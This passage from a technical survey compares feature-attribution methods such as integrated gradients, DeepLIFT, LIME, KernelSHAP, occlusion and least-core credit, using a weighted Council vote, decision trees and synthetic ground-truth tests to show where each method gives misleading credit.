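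3. Multiplying this average by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{w_i(x_i - x'_i)}{w \cdot (x - x')}\,\left[f(x) - f(x')\right].$$

The shape of $g$ affects only the total in the brackets, so each feature's share of that total doesn't depend on how steep the curve is or where its threshold lies.

For the all-yes input with an all-no baseline, integrated gradients assigns 4/17 of the credit to each large country, 2/17 each to the Netherlands and Belgium, and 1/17 to Luxembourg. These are the Shapley shares for the vote total. Luxembourg gets about 6% of the credit for a result it can never change, even when $k$ is so large that the probability nearly equals the label. It would get the same 6% if the Council required all 17 votes, which would give Luxembourg a veto.

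### Why the powerless voter gets a share

Along the straight path, all six governments move gradually from no to yes together. The probability passes one half when each casts about 68% of its votes in favour. The other five governments then contribute 10.8 votes and Luxembourg contributes 0.7, so the total would fall below the 11.5 threshold without Luxembourg. The model does respond to Luxembourg at this point, but the point can't occur in a real vote because no government can cast 68% of its votes.

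Whether Luxembourg's 6% share is an error depends on which output it is meant to explain. It is right for the vote total and wrong for the labels of real votes, though it would be reasonable for the label if governments could split their votes. Luxembourg deserves some credit for the probability, but its share stays at 1/17 no matter how little its vote can raise it.

Integrated gradients satisfy the dummy axiom as Sundararajan and colleagues state it, which requires a score of zero for any variable on which the function "does not depend (mathematically)". The smoothed Council rule does depend on Luxembourg at fractional inputs, so the axiom allows Luxembourg a nonzero score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) requires the scores to depend only on how the model maps its whole domain to outputs. The rule with weights 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 is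 equivalent for yes-or-no votes, but it gives Luxembourg zero and each large country 1/4. This violates neither axiom because the two versions differ at fractional inputs. Anyone relying on such an axiom for yes-or-no data should check which inputs it covers.

Integrated gradients and Shapley scores can also differ when every value along the path is possible. For the minimum of two features, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole output to the first feature, because it is the smaller one along the path. The Shapley scores are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

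Steep models also make the integral hard to compute. Software approximates it by adding up the gradients at evenly spaced points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually get within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output. With $k = 10$, almost all of the change in the Council's output happens within about 5% of the path. The scores add up to 0.24 instead of 1 with 20 points, and to 1.03 with 50. With $k = 100$, they add up to 1.42 even with 300 points. Each input's share of the total is still right in this example, because the gradients have the same ratios at every point. In a deeper network the ratios can vary along the path, so missing the jump can also change the ranking of the inputs.

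### Input-times-gradient and DeepLIFT

Input-times-gradient multiplies each feature's value by its gradient. According to Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, this implicitly uses a baseline of all zeros. The method estimates each feature's contribution by assuming that the slope at the input stays the same back to zero.

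Multiplying the gradient by the input value makes sense for a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a capital forecast of $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show which investment earns more per euro. If someone puts 100 euros into the first and 1 into the second, the products, 105 and 10, show how much each contributes to the forecast.

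Near a threshold, however, the products can be badly wrong. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that outputs 0 until $x$ reaches 10 and $x - 10$ after that. Just above 10, the output is still nearly zero, but the input-times-gradient score for $x$ has jumped from 0 to just over 10. For the Council's all-yes vote, every feature is 1, so the products equal the gradients, which are close to zero.

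Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation at the input with its activation at a reference input. It then works backwards through the network, but at each nonlinear unit it replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the example above, this makes the score for $x$ rise smoothly from zero.

For a model of the form $g(w \cdot x)$, this ratio is the average slope from the second step of the derivation. DeepLIFT therefore gives the same scores as integrated gradients, including 1/17 for Luxembourg, and needs only one backward pass.

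DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can differ in deeper networks because gradients obey the chain rule, but the ratios DeepLIFT uses in their place need not. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function in different ways. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives those scores for one and 2 and −1 for the other. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated integrated gradients well, but not in recurrent networks that multiply signals together, where its scores may not add up to the change in output.

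### Jumps in decision trees

A decision tree's output is constant between splits, so its gradient is zero at almost every input and undefined at the splits. Integrating the gradient from the baseline to the input therefore gives zero for every feature, even when the tree's output differs between those two points.

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) solves this by attributing the smooth changes along the path separately from the jumps. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, explain how this works for trees. The algorithm finds every split that the straight path crosses and assigns each jump in the output to the feature tested at that split. If the path crosses several splits at once, the jump is divided among their features using the Shapley formula.

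Suppose a bank accepts applicants who earn at least 30,000 euros and have gone at least two years without a missed payment. An applicant earns 50,000 euros and has gone five years, and the baseline is an income of 20,000 euros and zero years. The straight path from the baseline to the applicant crosses the income threshold a third of the way along, but the output stays at "reject" because the payment record is still too short. The payment record reaches two years at 40% of the way, and the output changes to "accept" there, so integrated gradients attributes the whole change to the payment record and none to income.

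If the applicant had earned 40,000, the path would have crossed the income split last, and income would have got all the credit. At exactly 45,000, the two features would share it equally. The result also depends on the scale used for income. If the bank's data contained the logarithm of income, the first applicant's path would cross the income split 44% of the way along, and all the credit would move from the payment record to income. In all these cases, the Shapley scores with the same baseline are 1/2 each. Ward and colleagues note that Shapley scores don't change when a feature is rescaled, even nonlinearly.

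In practice, Ward and colleagues, who work at the lending-software company Zest AI, average over many baselines, which makes these sudden reversals less severe. They prefer the straight path because it usually stays closer to real data than the combinations used for Shapley scores.

For yes-or-no features, the jumps can help the method. If a tree represents the Council's rule with every split halfway between no and yes, the path from all-no to all-yes crosses every split at once. The Shapley formula then gives Germany 14/60, the Netherlands 9/60 and Luxembourg 0. The smoothed model agrees with the tree on every real vote, but it gives Luxembourg 1/17 because it treats half votes differently.

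### What a locally faithful score must look like

In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) defend the plain gradient for differentiable classifiers with continuous features and define two kinds of faithfulness.

Qualitative faithfulness requires the sign of a feature's score to match the direction of the feature's effect. Increasing a feature with a positive score must raise the classifier's probability, and decreasing it must lower the probability. The reverse must hold for a negative score. Local faithfulness requires this only for sufficiently small changes, while global faithfulness requires it for changes of any size. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would meet these requirements, so a stronger version also requires that a feature with a score of zero has no effect.

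The gradient always satisfies the local requirement. Any method that contradicts the gradient's sign violates the requirement, because if the output rises when the feature increases slightly and falls when it decreases slightly, the slope can't be negative.

Quantitative faithfulness concerns the size of the scores. If $C$ is the probability, $s$ the list of scores and $h$ a small change to the input, then

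$$C(x + h) = C(x) + h \cdot s + e(h),$$

where the error $e(h)$ must shrink faster than $h$ itself. Only the gradient satisfies this. If a different list of scores also did, the difference between the two predictions would have to shrink faster than $h$, but it shrinks only in proportion to $h$. This is essentially the definition of a derivative, so the theorem is less a discovery about explanations than a precise statement of what the gradient is good for.

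For some models, no sign of a feature's attribution score is globally faithful. Potyka and colleagues give the example $\sigma(x^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The output is 0.56 at $x = -0.5$, 0.50 at $x = 0$ and 0.73 at $x = 1$. Starting from −0.5, a small increase in $x$ lowers the output and a large one raises it, so neither a positive nor a negative score is right for both changes. A score of zero would also be wrong, because $x$ does affect the output. Health models can behave like this, since both a very low and a very high body weight may signal danger.

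With a baseline of 0, the integrated gradient at $x = -0.5$ is +0.06, although the slope there is negative. The score is correct, because moving from 0 to −0.5 raised the output, but someone who took it as advice to increase $x$ would lower the output instead.

If raising a feature never lowers the output, as in the smoothed Council, the gradient's sign is correct for changes of any size, but its magnitude is reliable only for small changes. With $k = 10$ and everyone voting yes, the linear prediction is accurate only for changes well below a tenth of a vote, and a government can't change its vote by so little. Potyka and colleagues restrict their claims to continuous data for this reason, and they blame much of the gradient's poor reputation on its use with discrete data such as words and pixel values.

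### Changing the path

Integrated gradients only partly avoid the problem of saturation. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, studied three networks that classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. They split each path at the point where the output had made 90% of its total change, which was on average between 28% and 49% of the way along. The attributions from the flat remainder were nevertheless 1.7 to 2.5 times as large overall as those from the first part. These large positive and negative values nearly cancelled when summed, but they still cluttered the map of individual pixels.

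Miglani and colleagues suggest using only the first part of the path. In all three networks, this ranked pixels better than the full path did, as tested by removing pixels and recording the change in output. It was also less sensitive to small changes in the image.

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, instead multiply each gradient by the output's rate of change at that point. They also concentrate the sampling points where the output changes fastest, and report that 50 points chosen this way work as well as 600 evenly spaced ones. Their method beat integrated gradients on pixel-insertion and pixel-deletion tests with three ImageNet models. With the extra factor, however, the scores no longer add up to the change in output. For the Council with $k = 10$, they add up to about 28 instead of 1.

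*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) averages over baselines sampled along the path and proves that this is the same as giving more weight to gradients near the input. With uniform sampling, the method cuts the variance caused by random gradient noise to a third, which experiments on three small synthetic functions confirmed. But it also shrinks the scores. For a linear function, it halves them while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its original value, so the noise is larger relative to the scores.

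All three methods keep the straight path and change only the weight of each part. For a model of the form $g(w \cdot x)$, the gradient's components have the same ratios at every point, so reweighting doesn't change the shares, and Luxembourg still gets 1/17.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, divide each change in output along the path using weights proportional to $e^{g_i^2/\tau}$, where $g_i$ is the feature's gradient and $\tau$ controls how evenly the credit is spread. Where the gradients are small, as on flat stretches, the weights are nearly equal, which suppresses noise. On ImageNet, the method's average lead on tests of faithfulness was only 0.44%, but it did much better at locating objects, and its attributions were about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method. However, spreading credit evenly is an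 easy way to achieve stability, and the formula gives positive weight even to a feature whose gradient is always zero. With $\tau = 3$, which worked well for several image models, Luxembourg gets 15% in the Council example with $k = 1$.

Other methods take a different path between the baseline and the input. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes only some of the features at each step, choosing them as it goes. Sarpong and Commey point out that the scores still add up correctly, but interchangeable features may no longer get equal scores. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), Kim and Lee add an image's broad structure before its fine detail. They report less noisy maps and better results than existing path methods on several image datasets.

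One solution for the Council is to follow paths on which countries switch from no to yes one at a time. When Luxembourg switches, the countries already voting yes always hold an even number of votes, so with a steep curve its score is almost zero. Averaging over all 720 orders gives the Shapley scores, which Ward and colleagues describe as an average over $n!$ paths.

Reveal-IG, the method in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026), also avoids fractional votes, but does so by moving through probability distributions instead of individual inputs. Each feature starts with the range of values found in the data and gradually narrows to its actual value. The method attributes the resulting change in the model's average output to the features. This average changes smoothly even for a decision tree.

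In one test, Murphy and Shrestha moved a small bump in a two-feature function around a circle while computing attributions for a fixed point far from the bump. The integrated gradients changed sharply whenever the bump crossed the straight path from the baseline to that point. Reveal-IG showed the same effect, but more weakly. On 1,000 ImageNet images and two networks, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure they report.

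We can apply the version for tabular data to the Council by starting each vote as a fair coin toss and making all six certain at the same rate. At every stage, the calculation averages only over whole yes-or-no votes. At the all-yes input, the scores exactly equal the marginal Shapley scores, including zero for Luxembourg.

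## Removing features one at a time and fitting a local linear model

Perturbation methods only run the model on altered copies of the input, so they need neither gradients nor a path. The simplest is occlusion, which replaces one feature with a baseline value and records how much the output falls. For $n$ features, this takes $n+1$ runs of the model. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods that remove features and connects them all to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a situation with and without the suspected cause.

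In the six-voter example, the baseline for each country is a no vote. When all six countries vote yes, no single removal defeats the motion, so all six score 0. When only Germany, France and Italy vote yes, removing any one of them defeats the motion, so each of the three scores 1. The scores add up to 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, although the label differs from its baseline value by 1 in both.

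Occlusion therefore gives no credit to features that can substitute for each other, and full credit to each of several features that are jointly required for the outcome. Adding features to the baseline one at a time does the reverse. For example, when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 and their baseline values are 0, occlusion gives each feature a score of 0 for the rule $x_1$ OR $x_2$ and 1 for the rule $x_1$ AND $x_2$. Adding features one at a time gives each a score of 1 for OR and 0 for AND.

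A nonzero occlusion score for the label still proves that the feature can matter, but a zero is only weak evidence that it can't. When every member votes yes, removing votes in pairs would reveal which ones back each other up. Removing any of 9 of the 15 pairs defeats the motion, and none of those 9 includes Luxembourg. But the group size needed isn't known in advance, and the number of groups to test can grow quickly with size. With 30 features, there are 435 pairs and 142,506 groups of five.

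### Fitting a line to random masks

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and KernelSHAP remove many features at once and let a regression divide the credit. Both follow the same steps.

1. Draw random masks. A mask $z$ has $z_i = 1$ if feature $i$ keeps its value and $z_i = 0$ if it is off.
2. Replace the features that are off and run the model to get an output $v(z)$.
3. Give each mask a weight $\pi(z)$.
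4. Choose the intercept $b$ and the coefficients $\beta_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\left[v(z) - b - \beta_1 z_1 - \dots - \beta_n z_n\right]^2,$$

and report the coefficients as the attributions.

LIME's weight is $e^{-m/(2\nu^2)}$, where $m$ is the number of features that are off and $\nu$ is a setting called the kernel width. KernelSHAP gives a mask with $s$ features on the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

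This weight is infinite for the empty and full masks, so the fit must match the model exactly on those two. For six features, the weights of masks with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 features on are in the ratio 6 : 1.5 : 1 : 1.5 : 6, so a nearly empty mask counts as much as a nearly complete one. Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP is LIME with these weights and no penalty on large coefficients.

The weights determine what the coefficients measure. If all 64 masks of the Council's all-yes vote have equal weight, the other countries are on equally often whether Germany is on or off, so Germany's coefficient is the average label with Germany on minus the average with Germany off. This is the same 10/32 as before, the Banzhaf value. Covert and colleagues prove that equal weights always give Banzhaf values.

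LIME multiplies a mask's weight by $q = e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$ for every feature that is off, which has the same effect as switching each feature on independently with probability $p = 1/(1+q)$. Germany's coefficient is again a difference between two averages, now under the $p$-biased distribution, so it equals the $p$-biased influence calculated earlier. As the width $\nu$ shrinks, $p$ approaches 1 and only masks with at most one feature off matter, so the coefficient approaches the occlusion score.

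| Weights | Germany, all six in favour | Netherlands, all six in favour | Germany, only the three large countries in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (Banzhaf) | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| LIME, default width of 2.12 | 0.340 | 0.208 | 0.279 |
| LIME, width 0.7 | 0.459 | 0.316 | 0.540 |
| LIME, width 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.992 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP (Shapley) | 0.233 | 0.150 | 0.333 |

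Luxembourg scores 0 in every row. At the default width, Germany seems to matter more when all six countries are in favour than when only the large ones are. At a width of 0.7, it seems to matter less. The voting rule is the same throughout, but the scores measure different things about it.

No LIME width reproduces the Shapley scores in the first two columns, because each width fixes one value of $p$, while the Shapley score averages over all values of $p$. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) derive a family of weighted Banzhaf measures from weighted fits and interpret the Banzhaf and Shapley versions as centres of mass of this family.

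KernelSHAP's scores also depend on its requirement to match the model both with all features present and with none. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a weighted fit without this requirement gives the Shapley scores plus a constant, which is the same for every feature and so doesn't change their ranking. In the all-yes case the constant is 0.077, so Germany would get 0.310, the Netherlands 0.227 and powerless Luxembourg 0.077 instead of 0.

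### How local is the fit?

The default width is $\sqrt{0.75n}$. At this width, the mask with every feature off has a weight of $e^{-2/3}$, or about half the weight of the original input, however many features there are. The fit is therefore less local than LIME's name suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, nevertheless recommend large widths, because the coefficients behave erratically at small ones. For a model trained on wine data, they found that one coefficient changed sign as the width varied. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) reports a simulation in which smaller widths recovered the known local structure more clearly, and notes that no rule for choosing the width is widely accepted when the structure is unknown. A wide kernel gives steadier coefficients, but they may describe a much larger region than the user has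 in mind.

A linear model also fits a threshold poorly. With equal weights, the best linear fit to the Council's rule explains only 53% of the variation in the label, and it predicts a label of −0.44 when everyone votes no. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves, for a simplified version of LIME, that the local error of the fitted model does not in general shrink to zero. Analysts should therefore report how well the model fits along with its coefficients.

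Even an exact calculation discards most of the information about the rule's behavior, because it reduces 64 outputs to seven numbers. Li and colleagues show how much the lost information can matter. They construct two four-player games in which the Shapley scores give the best possible order for adding players. When they add the two games together, the Shapley scores give the worst possible order.

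### LIME on step functions

LIME divides each continuous feature's range into bins, by default four with a quarter of the training data in each. For each feature, it draws a bin at random and then a value within that bin. The feature counts as on if its new value falls in the same bin as the original.

Garreau and von Luxburg derive the coefficients that this procedure approaches as the number of samples grows, for any bounded model, when the linear fit has no penalty. Each coefficient amounts to the weighted average output when the feature stays in its bin, minus the weighted average when it falls outside. A feature the model never uses therefore gets a coefficient of zero. The formula is also linear in the model, so the coefficients for a decision tree are the sum of those for its leaves, where each leaf is a box with a constant value inside and zero outside.

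Suppose a bank flags a payment if its amount is in the top quarter and its time of day is in the latest quarter. With two features and LIME's default settings, the formula gives these scores:

| Payment | Flagged | Amount | Time of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, late | Yes | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Large, early | No | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| Small, early | No | −0.08 | −0.08 |

For the large, early payment, the time of day alone guarantees that the bank won't flag it. The amount doesn't affect this outcome, yet it gets the larger score. Garreau and von Luxburg call such scores artefacts. A feature can get a positive score where the model is completely flat, because the input lines up with a distant box in one direction. They expect the problem to be less visible with many features, since such alignments are then rarer. The score of 0.23 doesn't describe the model near this payment, though one could defend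 it as a correct average over the whole range of payments.

The bins cause a more serious problem for threshold-like classifiers. Two inputs that share all their bins get the same coefficients, apart from sampling noise. If the bank flags only the largest 1% of payments, a flagged payment and an unflagged one at the 80th percentile fall in the same bin, and LIME explains both in the same way. More bins would separate them, but changing the number of bins can also distort the coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg applied LIME to a ten-feature linear model at an input in the middle of the data. Going from four bins to five made all ten coefficients almost zero, because the average of the middle bin equals the average of the other four.

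For an input inside a box that fills its bins, their formula gives every feature a coefficient of 1, the occlusion score, as the kernel width approaches zero. Their statement that all coefficients vanish in this limit is therefore wrong. Their experiments do show coefficients near zero, probably because the software adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which dominates the fit once almost every sample has a negligible weight.

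### Building attributions from boxes

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) build a general theory of attribution from step functions. They decide what the attributions should be for a function that is 1 inside a box and 0 outside. Then they approximate the model by a sum of such functions and add up the attributions. In the limit, each attribution is an integral of the model's output, and choosing an attribution method means choosing the weight of each region of the input space.

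In the simplest example, a model has two features between 0 and 1. For each box, the first feature's score is zero if its value lies outside the box's range for that feature, and otherwise it is the length of the box's range for the second feature. Adding these scores across the boxes gives the partial dependence, which is the average output when the first feature keeps its value and the second takes every value equally often. The theory also gives exact formulas for decision trees, random forests and piecewise linear networks.

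If a tree represents the Council's rule with every split halfway between no and yes, this method gives Germany 0.375 at the all-yes input, the Netherlands 0.313 and Luxembourg 0.219. Luxembourg's score is the average label, because fixing its vote changes nothing. Subtracting that average from every score leaves 0.156, 0.094 and 0, exactly half of each country's influence. Taimeskhanov and Garreau deliberately dropped the requirement that unused features score zero because they consider the usual axioms too restrictive. Anyone using these scores to find null features therefore needs to compare them with the average output instead of zero.

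They also prove that, for smooth models, every method that meets three common axioms gives roughly the gradient times the change in the feature. The possible error grows with the model's curvature. The smoothed Council rule with $k = 10$ has a maximum curvature of about 550, while its output ranges only from 0 to 1, so the theorem barely constrains attribution scores for steep thresholds.

### Replacement values and unfamiliar inputs

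All these methods replace a removed feature with some other value. According to Covert and colleagues' comparison, occlusion uses zeros, LIME uses default values for images and random draws for tabular data, and KernelSHAP uses values from the data. LIME and KernelSHAP may therefore disagree because of their replacement values, their weights or both. An analyst can separate these causes by running both fits on the same masked inputs.

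Replacing a feature with zero can also fail to remove anything. A black pixel already has the value zero, so occlusion gives it no credit even if the model recognises the object by its black parts. Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only removal method consistent with the axioms of probability. But conditional averages can give credit to features that the model ignores, as the copied-feature example showed.

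Masked inputs can also be unlike anything in the training data. LIME samples each feature separately, so it ignores correlations between features. Suppose Germany, France and Italy always vote together in the training data. A tree that uses only Germany's vote and a tree that uses only Italy's then agree on every real case, but LIME credits only Germany for the first and only Italy for the second. Both explanations are faithful, and they differ only because LIME tests combinations of votes that never occur.

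Almost every masked image is unlike the images the network was trained on. If each of 64 patches has a one-half chance of staying visible, fewer than one mask in 10,000 keeps at least three quarters of the picture. The fit then mostly describes how the network responds to pictures with about half their patches missing. Some methods in Covert and colleagues' framework avoid this mismatch by training the model with missing features or by training a separate model for each set of features. The first approach has to be used during the model's training, and the second explains the training procedure more than any one model.

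### Sampling noise

LIME draws its masks at random, so its coefficients vary from run to run. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, but their bound is very loose. For ten features, four bins, the default width and an output between −1 and 1, it requires more than $10^{20}$ samples for 95% confidence in an error below 0.1. LIME uses 5,000 samples by default, and in their experiments the average over 100 runs with that many samples closely matched the theory.

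Noise also makes it harder to tell a weak feature from a null one. If we drew 1,000 random masks for the Council instead of listing all 64, Luxembourg's coefficient under equal weights would have a standard error of 0.018. Sampling random orders for the Shapley score avoids this problem because, with a fixed baseline, each of Luxembourg's contributions is exactly zero, and so is their average.

Narrow kernels make the noise much worse. When the kernel is very narrow, only masks with fewer than two features off matter, but with 20 features, a sample of 5,000 random masks has only about a one in ten chance of including any. Removing a feature directly is a better way to measure the effect of its removal.

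### A distracting marker

In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) tested how much the weights matter in practice. They trained two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, to distinguish dogs, cats and birds, after adding a red marker to every dog image and 30% of the cat images. They then explained the networks' raw score for "cat" on cat images with the marker. The marker raised this score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when the rest of the image already provided strong evidence of a cat.

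They compared Shapley and Banzhaf scores with the least core, another way of dividing credit from game theory. The credits $x_i$ must add up to the value of the full set of features, and they must satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i \geq v(S) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every set } S,$$

with $\varepsilon$ as small as possible. No set of features then gets much less credit than it could earn alone. Li and colleagues show that this is also a linear fit, but one that limits the largest error instead of the squared error.

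At the Council's all-yes vote, the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 1/4. Each large country gets 1/4 and Luxembourg gets 0. The Netherlands and Belgium can split the remaining 1/4 in any way, so the method needs an extra rule to choose a split. The most equal split gives them 1/8 each. The credits are then proportional to 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the alternative weights that give the same labels as the treaty's weights.

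Nagarajan and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches and averaged the credit of the patches that the marker covered by at least 40%.

| Network | Least core | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.220 | 0.076 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.419 | 0.355 |

The least core gives the marker less credit than Shapley and Banzhaf scores do because it limits a group's total credit. The other patches' credits must add up to at least the value of those patches without the marker, minus $\varepsilon$, so the marker's credit can't exceed its effect on the complete image plus $\varepsilon$. That effect is the marker's occlusion score when all its patches are removed together. Shapley and Banzhaf scores also average over incomplete images, where the marker often helped.

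The averages in the table cover 74 images for ResNet-50 and 80 for ViT-B/16. All of these images come from sets chosen because the marker's effect changed sign, so the averages probably overstate the typical difference. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026), used 100 correctly classified cat images without selecting them by the sign of the marker's effect. Least-core methods still gave the marker negative credit more than twice as often as Shapley scores did.

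Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary photographs. They selected 354 distracting regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16, again requiring a change of sign. The Shapley score exceeded the least-core credit in more than 80% of cases for both networks. For randomly placed regions, the least-core credit was higher on average. In a picture of a stove, adding the fire to most of the other evidence lowered the score for "stove" from 9.00 to 7.80, but the fire still received a Shapley score of 3.60 and a least-core credit of 0.85.

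They also treated the marker as a single feature and varied the probability $p$ of keeping each of the other patches, which has the same effect as changing LIME's kernel width. As $p$ rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the difference between the marker's weighted Banzhaf score and its least-core credit fell from 0.457 to −0.145 for ResNet-50, and from 1.742 to −0.093 for ViT-B/16. They kept the networks, images and masking method the same.

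The experiment has no independent correct answer, so it can't show that the Shapley score is wrong. A positive score is reasonable as a measure of whether the marker tends to help when parts of the image are missing. To test whether the marker hurts when the whole image is present, occlusion needs only two runs of the network, while the least core used about 6,400. The occlusion result is still approximate, because removing the marker's patches also removes some of the picture around it.

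## Setting up a test in which the right answer is known

The marker experiment ended without a verdict because nobody knew how much credit the marker deserved. To find out whether an attribution method is faithful, we can run it on a model whose dependence on each feature we already know. Such a test has seven steps:

1. Choose a rule whose dependence on each feature is known, including some null features.
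2. Generate labelled data from the rule.
3. Train a model on the data, or build one by hand.
4. Check that the model computes the rule.
5. Define the right answer before running any attribution method.
6. Choose a measure of agreement between the attributions and the right answer.
7. Repeat with other random seeds and other rules.

A mistake at any step can make a faithful method look bad or an unfaithful one look good.

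### The rule and the data

A simple majority vote among equal members would be a poor test, because every feature deserves the same score, and a method could ignore the model, assign equal scores and still be fully correct. A test based on the Council's rule is harder to pass without using the model, because the six members deserve three different scores, one of which is zero.

If we draw 200 votes at random, about three of the Council's 64 patterns will probably be missing, and the model could label those either way without making an error on the sample. With six features, it is easier to list every input. For the rule that requires all 20 features to be 1, a model that always outputs 0 will be right on almost all random inputs. Adding more accepted cases solves this, but if the right answer is an average over inputs, such as influence, the analyst must then state which distribution the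 average is taken over.

The features should also vary independently. If the three large countries always voted together in the data, we could not tell from the rule which of their votes the model had learned to use.

### What the model has learned

A trained model may learn a simpler version of the rule than the analyst intended. A linear model trained on all 64 labelled votes gives Luxembourg a weight of zero, because flipping Luxembourg's vote never changes a label. Integrated gradients would then correctly give Luxembourg a score of zero, and the test would miss the false credit that Luxembourg receives under the treaty's weights. We therefore have to set the treaty's weights by hand to test them.

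*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets up tests with known answers for a range of simple behaviours by pairing each synthetic dataset with a handcrafted network that fits it perfectly. If an attribution method does badly, the reason can't be that the network learned the wrong rule. But a handcrafted network may be unlike any that training produces, so the paper also tests trained networks.

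Even a highly accurate trained model can differ from the voting rule in which members have influence. Suppose a model labels 63 of the 64 votes correctly but passes the motion when only Germany, France, the Netherlands and Luxembourg are in favour, with 11 votes between them. The model is 98% accurate, but Luxembourg now has an influence of 1/32, because that motion fails without its support. A small positive score for Luxembourg is therefore correct for this model, but a test that uses zero as the right answer would count it as an error.

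Even a model that labels every binary input correctly can behave arbitrarily between those inputs, and gradient methods depend on that behavior. For example, we can subtract $10x(1-x)$ from the vote total in the smoothed Council model with $k = 10$, where $x$ is Luxembourg's vote. This term is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1, so the model's outputs on all 64 real votes stay the same. But when everyone votes yes, the slope of the total is now 11 for Luxembourg and 4 for Germany. Integrated gradients from the all-no baseline give Luxembourg 29% of the credit and Germany 18%.

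Both methods describe the model correctly, since it does respond to fractional votes in this way. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. On a rule that is true when any of ten features is true, input-times-gradient had a mean squared error of 3.287 for the handcrafted network and 0.066 for trained networks, although all of them computed the rule almost exactly. Anyone testing gradient methods should therefore also check the model at intermediate points, or say that the test concerns how well these methods suit yes-or-no data.

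### Fixing the right answer

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two kinds of ground truth. One concerns the process that generated the data, and the other concerns the model's own behaviour. They choose the second and define the right score for a part $S_j$ of the input as

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j),$$

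where $x \setminus S_j$ is the input with that part removed. Their synthetic data let them remove a part cleanly, without creating an input unlike the rest.

This is the occlusion score, so occlusion is correct by construction. By this standard, every country's correct score for the label of the Council's all-yes vote is zero, and any method that credits Germany is wrong. If the right answer is instead the Shapley score with an all-no baseline, the correct score for Germany is 0.233. If it is the Banzhaf value, the correct score is 0.313. An analyst who chooses among these after seeing the results can decide which method wins.

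All three definitions give Luxembourg a score of zero and the three large countries equal scores. It makes sense to report these two checks separately from the error in the sizes of the scores, because a method that fails either check fails it under all three definitions.

### A feature that helps without predicting

Whether the right answer is defined by the model's behaviour or by the data matters most for suppressor variables. These are features that carry no information about the label by themselves but improve predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

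Suppose a clinic tests for a disease. Let $z$ be 1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one. The main measurement, $x_1$, is the sum of $z$ and a disturbance that is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A second measurement, $x_2$, equals the disturbance alone.

| Patient | Disturbance | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sick | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Healthy | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
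| Healthy | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Each value of $x_2$ is as common among the sick as among the healthy, so a model that used only $x_2$ would be right half the time. A model that used only $x_1$ would be right three quarters of the time, because $x_1 = 0$ occurs in both groups. A model that uses both, with a weight of 1 on $x_1$ and −1 on $x_2$, is always right.

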